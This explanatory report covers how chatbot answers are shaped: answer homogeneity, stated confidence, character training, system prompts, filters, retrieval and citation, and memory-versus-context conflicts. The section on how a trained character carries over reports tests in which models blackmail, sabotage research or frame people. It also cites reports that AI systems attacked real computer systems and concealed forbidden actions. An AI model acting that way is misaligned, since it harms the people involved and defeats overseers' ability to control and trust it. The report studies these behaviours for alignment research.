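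In the best-known measurement of this sameness, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then computed a similarity score for each pair of answers, which is close to 1 when the two mean much the same thing. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. When asked for a short product description of an iPhone case, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

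In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these scores mean little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score much higher even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, among the original answers, pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a decoding method meant to increase variety. The effect is therefore real, but the first comparison made it look much larger than it is. *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the unrelated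 pairs as only a reference for the scale.

The two teams also disagree about the original study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two groups of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each answer compared time to. Among answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used something related to weaving. That is less varied than two equal groups would be, although the answers also include many rare metaphors. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

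Neither study shows how much of this comes from post-training. Time as a river is an ancient metaphor, and a model that had only copied human habits might use it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people for comparison, but suspected that chatbots had written most of what they received. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or may have been trained on one another's output. The better evidence for post-training comes from Zhang and colleagues and several earlier teams, who found that pretrained models give more varied answers than the assistants made from them.

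### Where stated confidence comes from

Chatbots often say how sure they are, but post-training may teach them to express confidence without teaching them to judge how likely they are to be right. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the training text behind such statements in 11 models with public training data. They asked each model 4,817 factual questions and then asked for the probability that its answer was right.

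For every reply, the researchers searched the pretraining and post-training data separately. In each, they looked for ten texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the number given. They then estimated each text's influence by how closely the effect of training the model on it would match the effect of training on the reply itself. A ratio above 1 means that texts about the subject usually had more influence on the stated confidence than texts merely about confidence, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

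The ratio was 0.75 in the pretraining data and 0.80 in the post-training data for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and 1.12 and 1.72 for the 7-billion-parameter version. When giving a probability, the smaller model seems to draw more on examples related to the question, and post-training examples account for most of that difference. The larger model seems to rely more on how people and chatbots usually express confidence. Larger models did not generally do better, and the same post-training methods raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others.

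These are estimates, since the researchers did not retrain any model without those texts. They also considered only texts that shared words with the conversation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "0.9" from a chatbot as a measurement of what it knows.

### How far a trained character carries over

The reward formula treats each prompt separately, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on one kind of conversation therefore changes replies in others. Developers rely on this because they cannot write examples for every situation.

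Anthropic describes the character it wants in *Claude's Constitution*, a document it uses in training, and warns that the model's behaviour may not always match that description. The company trains Claude to be warm and conversational, but Anthropic's *persona selection model* argues that assistants would behave in human-like ways even without special effort from developers. So some of a chatbot's tone probably comes from pretraining on human writing.

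*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well training in good conduct transfers. The researchers put models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. At baseline, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then produced new transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as being open about uncertainty and respecting society's rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant explained its ethical reasons more often in these transcripts. After training on them, the model misbehaved about 3% of the time.

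The most efficient training data was quite unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the model trained on them also did better in a broader audit. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each draft answer to fit the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%.

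Training on documents also helped. When the team trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Tice and colleagues found a similar effect from positive text about AI in pretraining. The model also learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a chat can teach a model that the assistant tends to make up facts about itself.

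Training on dilemmas that closely copied the test transferred less well. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more cautious about the same company's work. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey wrote seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, whose experiments mostly used older models and a fixed set of invented scenarios. The cautious view is probably the safer guide for a current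 chatbot in an unfamiliar situation. The earlier results still show that transfer depends heavily on which examples developers choose.

The character can also depend on what the model is called. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe.

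### Changing answers without changing weights

Developers can use the system prompt to give an assistant a new name, a new tone or a list of forbidden topics. This changes x in the formula but not the weights. A new system prompt takes effect in the next conversation, and removing it restores the old behaviour. How much a system prompt changes behaviour depends on the model, which is why GPT-5.3-chat and o4-mini searched at such different rates under the same instructions.

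Zhang and colleagues publish a system prompt of a few lines that tells the model to give five possible responses to every query, each with a probability. The developer can have the model sample from all possible answers or only from unlikely ones, with probabilities below 0.10. If the user then asks for a short story about a bear, the model writes five stories instead of one.

The researchers call this method verbalized sampling. In creative writing, it made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, and it recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety. When they asked for names of US states, direct requests kept producing California and Texas, but the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet listed under verbalized sampling were close to how often each state appears in a large public corpus. Post-training had made the other states less likely as answers, but the model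 could still produce them in something like their original proportions.

Asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the published system prompt with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the system prompt covered 77.6%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. This test only involved listing facts, however, and Zhang and colleagues found that their method beat plain requests for a list in creative writing.

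Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the wording of the request, telling models to act as a poet known for startling imagery and to avoid clichés. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The estimated number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Rewording clearly makes answers less concentrated, but it may not add many new ideas. Developers can also try to increase variety during training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep good but rare answers in the preference data or reward novelty directly.

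System prompts can also make behaviour worse. In 2025 the company xAI blamed changed instructions for a run of offensive replies from its chatbot Grok. Kutasov and colleagues found that a prompt beginning "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals" increased misconduct. But when they placed the same prompt before examples of good behaviour in training, the model learned to behave well despite it, and misbehaved even less once it was removed.

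An output filter is a separate program, sometimes another model, that checks a reply after the model has written it and can block or replace it. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the filter blocks A. If the product shows a stock apology instead, users see the apology 60% of the time. If the product makes the model try again until a reply passes, they see B 75% of the time and C 25%. In both cases, anyone who runs the weights without the filter still gets A 60% of the time.

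If a filter starts checking a reply after it has begun to appear, the user may see text vanish, as happens in the DeepSeek app. When the refusal comes from the model's weights, the user sees only an ordinary reply that declines to answer, and an instruction in a hidden system prompt can produce exactly the same text.

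## How retrieval selects what the model reads

The outside pages a chatbot reads depend on a search process as well as on its weights and system prompt. When someone asks for Claude Shannon's birth date, software has to pick a few passages from billions of web pages and put them into the context. The model first decides whether to search and, if so, turns the question into queries. A search engine scores pages against those queries, and the product may then rescore the best ones, cut them to fit the context and put them in order. If any of these steps drops a page, the model can use its contents only if it learned them in training.

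### Deciding whether to search

Whether a chatbot searches depends on the model, the developer's instructions and the wording of the user's question. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) reports a test using questions that the models' training data did not cover. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% to 99% of the questions that contained a time word, such as "recent" or "2025", but on only 77% to 82% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 34% of the questions with a time word and 2% of those without one. Adding a year to a question can therefore trigger a search.

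Searching usually helps, but not always. Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which models had chosen to search and ran them again with search switched off. An automatic grader scored the factual accuracy of each answer out of 5. With search, GPT-5.3-chat's score rose from 2.81 to 3.50, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. The grader came within one point of human raters only 67% of the time, so Claude's small loss may not be real, but there is no sign that its much more frequent searching made its answers more accurate.

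The right amount of searching depends on the use. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as extra searches that use more resources than the added correct answers are worth. It notes that a chatbot can stop searching early in casual chat, while legal research needs exhaustive coverage.

### Turning the question into queries

The model rarely searches for exactly what the user typed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers send to the browser, which includes the search queries. GPT-5.3 Instant, a fast setting, wrote about one query per answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons before it replies, wrote almost 12 over about three rounds of searching, though on a different set of questions. Its later queries were narrower, and over half were restricted to a particular website.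 For questions in Chinese, GPT-5.3 Instant searched only in English in 67% of runs. Those answers presumably drew on quite different pages from those a Chinese query would have found.

Earlier conversation also affects the queries. In chats that users donated to Amani and colleagues, about 80% of the terms in the first queries appeared somewhere in the conversation so far, and only 30% in the latest message. The same question can therefore retrieve different pages in different chats. The text a model retrieves also affects its later queries. In a log of 14 million search requests from AI agents, 54% of the new terms in later queries appeared in text the agent had already retrieved (Ning, Long and colleagues, *Agentic Search in the Wild*, 2026).

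Rewriting a question into search queries can lose information. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared searches using 830 original questions with searches using sets of queries that six models wrote from them. The original questions found 7 to 13 percentage points more of the pages needed for the answer. In a separate comparison, however, a model that searched one step at a time found 50% of the needed pages, against 37% for the original question with the same number of pages. The risk seems to come from splitting up a question in advance, because the model writes the queries before it has read any results.

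### Scoring pages by words and by meaning

A search engine indexes its pages in advance so that it can score them quickly when a query arrives. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still widely used, scores a page by the words it shares with the query. One common version is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \ln\frac{N+1}{n_w+0.5} \cdot \frac{f_{w,d}\,(k+1)}{f_{w,d} + k\left(1-b+b\,L_d/\bar{L}\right)}$$

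The sum runs over the words w in query q. N is the number of pages in the index and n_w is the number that contain w, so the logarithm gives rare words more weight. f is the number of times w appears on page d, L_d is the page's length, and L̄ is the average page length. Developers choose k and b, often around 1.2 and 0.75.

The constant k limits the benefit of repeating a word. On a page of average length, with k at 1.2, a second occurrence raises the word's contribution by 38%, and further repetition can never raise it above 2.2 times its value for a single occurrence. The constant b lowers the scores of long pages, which would otherwise match many queries just by containing more words.

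Scoring by meaning relies on an embedding model, which turns any text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the query's list and the page's list:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

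Suppose the query is "claude shannon birth date" and the index contains two short, invented pages. The first, from a baby-name site, is "Claude or Shannon? Choosing a name before your new baby's birth date". The second, a biography, is "Claude Shannon, founder of information theory, was born on April 30, 1916".

If "claude" appears on one page in 1,000, "shannon" on one in 2,000, "birth" on one in 50 and "date" on one in 10, their weights are 6.9, 7.6, 3.9 and 2.3. Both pages are 12 words long, which we take as the average length, and no query word appears twice on either page, so the second factor in the formula is always 1. The baby-name page contains all four words and scores 20.7. The biography scores 14.5 because it contains only "claude" and "shannon", and BM25 treats "born" and "birth" as unrelated words.

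In this example, each embedding has three numbers, which roughly represent life stories, science and baby names. The query's embedding is (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), the baby-name page's is (0.2, 0.1, 0.9) and the biography's is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Page | Shared words (BM25) | Meaning (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Baby-name site | 20.7 | 0.34 |
| Biography | 14.5 | 0.97 |

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and a single number is seldom so easy to interpret. Searching by meaning is also not always better than matching exact text. If someone searches for a part number, the exact characters matter, and the embeddings of two neighbouring part numbers may be almost the same.

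Many systems therefore combine the two scores. A popular method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only a page's rank in each list and adds up 1/(60 + rank). In the example, each page comes first in one list and second in the other, so both get 1/61 + 1/62 and tie.

### Reranking, cutting and ordering

A reranker can break the tie. This slower model takes the query and a page together and scores how well the page answers the query. It would probably favour the biography, which gives a date of birth. It has to run separately for every page, so developers use it only on the best candidates from the first scoring, which means it cannot restore a page that the first scoring left out.

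The product then shortens the list. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT's search returned about 14 results per query on average and DeepSeek's about five. The model often gets only an excerpt from each page. Among the excerpts that Jiang and colleagues recorded, about 17% of those from cited pages had at least 500 characters, compared with under 2% of those from uncited pages. Longer excerpts may give the model more information to use, or the search may return longer excerpts from certain kinds of page.

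More search results do not guarantee a better answer. In one experiment in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, the researchers gave models a wrong hint about the answer. When each search returned more results, the share of needed pages that were retrieved rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

Finally, the software puts the passages in order, usually with the best-scoring ones first. Developers can tune every step to some extent, but they leave part of the work to the model:

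| Step | What developers can tune | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to search | Instructions on when to search, a switch for the user | Whether to search for a particular message |
| Queries | Instructions, limits on queries and rounds | The wording, and whether to search again |
| Scoring | The pages in the index, k and b, the embedding model, the weight of each score | Nothing directly |
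| Reranking | The reranker and the number of candidates | Nothing directly |
| Cutting | The number of results and the length of excerpts | Which pages to open in full, if the product allows it |
| Ordering | The rule for placing passages in the context | Nothing directly |

A programmer who builds a search system from scratch controls every setting in the middle column, but an AI company fixes most of them in its ready-made search tool.

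### A replay of the searches

Because companies publish few of these settings, researchers mostly have to work out their effects from outside. In October 2026, Chen and Koudas published the most detailed attempt so far. Over 90 days, they collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity through the companies' APIs, the interfaces programmers use to call a model. Most of the answers were to 651 questions about home internet service in the United States, and the rest were to 55 questions about business software for architects, engineers and builders. They later put the questions through the APIs again and recorded what happened between question and answer.

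In this replay, ChatGPT's model consulted about 26 pages per home-internet question and cited 3. All 22,315 links it cited were among its search results. The model cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. Some of this decline comes from the order itself, since the same researchers found in controlled tests that the model cites a source more often when that source is listed first.

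ChatGPT's model wrote about four search queries per question, kept 43% of the question's words and added the current year to 23% of the queries. Between two runs on the same day, the queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%.

Chen and Koudas then asked why ChatGPT cites some pages of a website much more often than others. They compared pages within each site to remove the advantage that every page on a popular site has. Fourteen features of the pages, including length, headings and how well the text matched the questions, explained 2.8% of the variation in citations. How often the replayed searches returned a page and how often they ranked it in the top five explained 32%. When they shuffled these retrieval figures among the pages of each site, the share the figures explained fell to 0.05%.

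Chen and Koudas found that, among pages on the same website, those with a title or paragraph that closely matched the questions people asked got more citations, but those with question-and-answer blocks did not. This undercuts a lot of commercial advice, including consultants' advice to publishers to add such blocks. Pages with the blocks did get 18.1% more citations when compared across all websites, but the blocks are common on sites that engines cite often for other reasons.

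How the search itself ranks pages is less clear. ChatGPT's ranking correlated only weakly with similarity of meaning (0.20) and even less with shared words (0.08), so most of the ranking depends on something the researchers could not observe. The results also differ from Google's: 97% of the pages that ChatGPT's search returned were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, although about half of the websites appeared there.

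These results are limited to two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and to commercial questions in English about the American market. They are also associations, because nobody changed a page's rank to see whether its citations changed too. In the business-software market, retrieval explained 30% of the variation and page features explained 10%, but with only 629 pages, that gap could be due to chance.

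The comparison of 32% with 2.8% is also a little uneven, because an engine can hardly cite a page that its search does not return. A strong link between retrieval and citation is therefore partly built in. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, show that this can affect the result. They studied AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, and attributed 77% of the variation in citations to whether a source had entered the engine's source list. The figure fell to 61% under a stricter definition that excluded sources with no chance of being cited. The 32% figure still shows that much of the selection happens before the model starts writing, but it doesn't explain why the search selected one page over another.

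The API may also return different pages from the chatbot that most people use. Jiang and colleagues put the same 80 questions to ChatGPT's website and to the API, 20 times each. The API's results, combined with five pages of Google results per question, included only 28% of the pages that ChatGPT's website cited with GPT-5.3 and 26% with GPT-5.5. When they counted whole sites instead of individual pages, the shares were about half. The study by Chen and Koudas is therefore better evidence about how selection works than about which pages a ChatGPT user would see.

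### Memory inside the search

The model writes the search queries, so its memory can affect what they retrieve. This would explain why ChatGPT's searches included a brand in 67% of cases when the model already named that brand without search, but in only 11% when it didn't. Chen and Koudas also asked each model, with search off, which websites it would recommend for each question.

The effect extends to websites. Among websites at the same rank in the search results, those that the model had named from memory had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. 47% of ChatGPT's citations went to websites that it had named from memory for the same question. The share was only 25% when the researchers used the names it gave for a different question, so a few famous sites that come up everywhere don't fully explain the match.

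ChatGPT added a brand name to only 3% of its search queries about business software, compared with 28% for home internet. Its model could name few business-software vendors and got their names from a first round of results instead. Similarly, when asked "When was the founder of information theory born?", a model that can already name Shannon can search for him directly. Otherwise, it has to find the name first and depends on whatever page supplies it.

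A company that appears often in the training corpus may therefore have an advantage even when a chatbot retrieves sources for every answer. The evidence is indirect, because well-known brands also have more pages, links and customers, and Chen and Koudas did not change what any model remembered. Still, the gap between known and unknown brands is too large to treat retrieval as independent of memory. If a chatbot names the same company with search on and off, the search results do not necessarily confirm its answer independently.

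### Which kinds of source the engines use

Engines differ widely in the sources they select. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (*Answer Bubbles*, 2026) ran 11,000 real Google queries through GPT-4o-mini with web search, Google's AI Overviews and ordinary Google Search. GPT's 100 most-cited websites overlapped by only about a quarter with the top 100 from either AI Overviews or ordinary Search.

| Share of sources | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews | Google Search |
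|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
| News | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were among the websites that ChatGPT's search returned most often in conversations that users donated. This seems to contradict the last row, but both results can be right because Huang and colleagues counted the pages that the model cited rather than those that the search returned. Chen and Koudas also found that ChatGPT's model often consulted Reddit threads but seldom cited them. The age of GPT-4o-mini may also account for some of the difference. Neither site was among those that Claude's search returned most often, while DeepSeek's search often returned pages from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network that was not prominent in the other chatbots' results.

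Location also matters. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked search engines and four language models about 1,901 news events from nine countries. For local users, only 41.3% of the news that ordinary search engines returned was from the user's own country. The language models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower, so they returned proportionally even more foreign news than the search engines did.

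Some of the pages that chatbots cite were written by chatbots. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their ordinary websites. They extracted text from 73% of the cited pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It flagged about 16% of the pages. The share was highest for Microsoft's Copilot, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. The ChatGPT figure seems to be a share of all its cited pages, including those without usable text, so the real share is probably nearer 10%.

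The overall figure is more likely too low than too high. In the researchers' checks, Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people but missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. An AI-written page may be accurate, but if its author relied on a model's memory, a chatbot that cites the page is presenting another model's memory as an outside source.

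### Why counts of sources disagree

Published figures for the number of sources in a ChatGPT answer range from 2 to almost 15:

| Study | Access and model | Questions | Sources per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Koudas | API, GPT-5.4 nano | Home internet | 2.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | API, GPT-4o-mini | Google queries | 3 (median) |
| Amani and colleagues | Consumer product, many models | Users' own conversations | 4.0 |
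| Jiang and colleagues | Consumer product, GPT-5.3 Instant | Mixed, English and Chinese | 5.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Consumer product, GPT-5.4 Thinking | A smaller mixed set | 7.8 |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Consumer product | Politics, health, environment | 14.7 |

The number of sources a chatbot cites depends partly on the model, since a setting that runs 12 queries collects more pages than one that runs a single query. It also depends on the question. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, ChatGPT cited about 20 sources per question on the environment and 10 on politics. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited an average of 6.9 sources per prompt over 587 prompts, but 3.4 for tasks with several constraints.

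Studies that use the API tend to report fewer cited sources per answer, but the API is probably not the main reason. When Jiang and colleagues put the same questions to the API and the website, the API cited 5.8 sources per answer with GPT-5.3 and the website cited 5.6, though most of the pages were different.

Researchers also count in different ways. Chen and Koudas's average includes the 31% of ChatGPT answers that had no citations, and without those answers it would be 2.9. Jiang and colleagues counted supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a reference, even if it doesn't display them separately. Allaham and Diakopoulos opened the full source list behind each answer.

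Chen and Koudas counted 0.3 sources per Perplexity answer, Allaham and Diakopoulos 7.9, and Zhang and colleagues 16.4. Mehri and colleagues used the same Perplexity service as Chen and Koudas and received 1,150 links with 77 answers, or about 15 per answer. Those links were in a separate citations field, whereas Chen and Koudas counted links within the answer, which is very likely why they found almost none.

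### What outsiders cannot see

The source list under an answer shows the pages the service credits, though people often take it as a list of what the model read. To see whether services reveal anything closer to that, Mehri and colleagues collected answers from four of them in July 2026 and looked for any list of candidate pages longer than the list of credited ones. They have a commercial interest in the subject because their company sells measurements of how visible brands are in AI answers, though much of their paper describes what such measurements cannot show.

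| Service | Answers | Pages in the candidate list | Candidates that the answer did not credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, API | 77 | 1,150 | 0 |
| Gemini, API | 179 | 741 | 0 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1,710 | Only one list, with 10,125 entries | Unknown |
| ChatGPT, consumer product | 180 | 1,481 | 1,476 |

Perplexity's "search results" field matched the citations exactly in every answer. Mehri and colleagues had planned a study that treated this field as a record of what the engine retrieved, but they withdrew the plan when they noticed the match. Gemini's candidate list also contained no uncited pages. Neither service therefore shows which pages the model read but did not cite.

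In Mehri and colleagues' data, only 5 of the 604 links that ChatGPT cited appeared in its visible search results. Chen and Koudas, in contrast, found all of ChatGPT's citations among its search results, and the share was about 95% in the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected. Chen and Koudas used the API, which returns the sources of each search. Mehri and colleagues used a commercial service that copies data from the ChatGPT website, and the list they received was probably the visible part of one search among several. Even the API's list may be incomplete, and only OpenAI can check it against what the model received.

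A source list may also include pages that the engine found after it began writing. Google states in its documentation that its models identify more supporting pages while they generate a response. Such a page could support a sentence without having contributed to it.

The queries are only partly visible. Gemini's API gave no queries for 108 of the 179 answers, and the data from ChatGPT's website usually showed just one. Let S be a set of queries that the engine writes for question q. The probability that the answer shows a particular source is then

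$$P(\text{source} \mid q) = \sum_{S} P(S \mid q)\; P(\text{source} \mid S)$$

Suppose an answer shows a company's page 90% of the time when the search queries name the company and 10% of the time when they don't (these numbers are invented). If the engine names the company in half of its searches, the page appears in 50% of answers. If a model update lowers that share to a quarter, the page appears in 30%. The page and its ranking for each query haven't changed, but an observer who can't see the queries can't tell whether the page dropped in the rankings or the engine changed its queries.

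Chance also affects which websites a chatbot cites. Mehri and colleagues sent 100 questions to ChatGPT three times on each of 12 occasions over six days. The sets of cited websites overlapped by 30% between repeats on the same occasion and by 28% between different days, so most of the apparent daily change was random variation between runs. A source missing from three answers in a row might still appear as much as 63% of the time.

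Website owners, unlike other outsiders, can see when an engine fetches one of their pages while answering, because the site's server records the visit whether or not the answer cites the page. The record does not show whether the model used the page, and an engine that works from a stored copy leaves no record.

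## When memory and retrieved text disagree

If a search returns a page saying that Claude Shannon was born in 1936, a model that has memorized 1916 could give either year. Researchers study such cases by putting a false statement into the context. In the standard test, they write "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for the capital of Poland. They count "Warsaw" as an answer from memory and "London" as an answer from the context.

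### Warsaw or London

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested how models answer when the prompt contradicts a fact they have memorized. They used 31 models with downloadable weights, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They paired 218 countries with wrong capitals to make 47,299 prompts, and added smaller sets of questions about athletes, books, companies and official languages. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorized answer 24% of the time, with 7% for company founders and 58% for official languages. Larger models generally gave the memorized answer more often, though how much more often varied a lot between model families.

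Many models also gave the memorized answer more often for famous countries. The researchers estimated fame from how often a country's name appears in a general collection of web pages, encyclopedia articles and news. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the share of memorized answers rose from 11% for the rarest tenth of countries to 75% for the most common tenth, and 17 of the 31 models clearly showed this pattern. Gottesman and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their Wikipedia-trained models.

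Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorized even the rare capitals well because they trained on 120 times as many tokens as Pythia. The word counts may also be a poor match for Qwen's training data. The result for Qwen3-14B may have a simpler explanation, since the model gave the memorized capital less than 3% of the time in every group of countries, leaving little room for frequency to make a difference.

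Post-training shifted the balance between memory and retrieved text in different directions in different models. It lowered the share of memorized answers by an average of 12.7 points in the Qwen3 models and 5 points in the Reasoning versions of Mistral's Ministral-3 models, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct versions. Individual comparisons varied much more. On book authors, post-training lowered the share by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 62 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral Instruct. The researchers gave every model plain text, without the markers that chat software puts around each turn, and examined only the first ten tokens of the answer, a method poorly suited to reasoning models. The results show that post-training can change the balance substantially, but they don't reliably indicate the direction of the change in a finished chatbot.

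The false statement in this test is a single bare sentence, but web pages usually say more. When Fouilhé and colleagues used a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the false claim, all 31 models gave the context's answer more often. The median increase was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen3-Base-8B rose from 0.39 to 0.97. Repetition also had a strong effect. When the context stated the false capital twice, every Pythia model chose it in 85% to 97% of cases. Search results often repeat one another, so a model may be especially likely to repeat a false claim that several sites have copied.

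An irrelevant paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's use of the context from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph often lowered it, by up to 39 percentage points.

The wording of the prompt had the largest effect. Given the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never chose the memorized capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but chose it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the same words for another country). A figure for how much a model relies on its context therefore means little without the exact prompt.

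*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) may partly explain why the balance shifts so easily. In the models the researchers studied, the preference for context or memory corresponds to a single direction in the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Adding to the numbers along that direction moved answers from one source to the other. The researchers found the direction using simple facts, but the same change also worked when the models read retrieved documents.

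### Why weak memory can look like obedience

When the prompt named the wrong author of a book, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models almost never gave the right one. Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for the authors without any false statement, and the same models still got none of them right. These models had not memorized the answers, so their errors after a false statement are not evidence that they favor context over memory.

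Suppose two models follow a false passage 60% of the time when they can answer the question correctly from memory and 95% of the time when they can't (these numbers are invented). The first model can answer 90% of the questions in a test from memory, so it follows false passages in 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 63.5% of cases. The second can answer 20% of them and follows false passages in 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 88% of cases. The second model's overall rate is higher only because it can answer fewer questions from memory, so a higher overall rate doesn't by itself show that a model gives more weight to retrieved text.

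A fair test therefore has to check what each model can answer without a passage. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models 3,629 questions about dated news events, first without a passage and then with one that supported the right answer, a false answer or neither. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended and some after. The main prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to give the answer it believed correct if the two conflicted. A second prompt told the model to check whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or decline. The table shows how often five models repeated the false answer from a false passage.

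| Model | Events after the cutoff, main prompt | Events before the cutoff, main prompt | Events before the cutoff, "check" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 42.7% | 74.8% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 33.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1% | 82.1% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 79.9% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 80.8% | 86.8% |

Under the main prompt, GPT-5.1 repeated false claims more than twice as often when the event came after its training data ended. But a model's knowledge doesn't fully explain how often it repeats false claims. Without a passage, o4-mini answered 62% of the earlier questions correctly and GPT-4.1 mini answered 60%, yet o4-mini repeated 34% of the false claims and GPT-4.1 mini repeated 82%. The two models seem to treat passages differently.

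The "check" prompt made all five models repeat more false claims about the earlier events. In 92% of GPT-5.1's new mistakes, the false claim replaced an answer that had been right under the main prompt. The model's accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. Both failures could occur on the same question. Asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini declined to answer when the passage gave the right name, the America First Caucus, but repeated the wrong name when the passage said "Freedom First Caucus".

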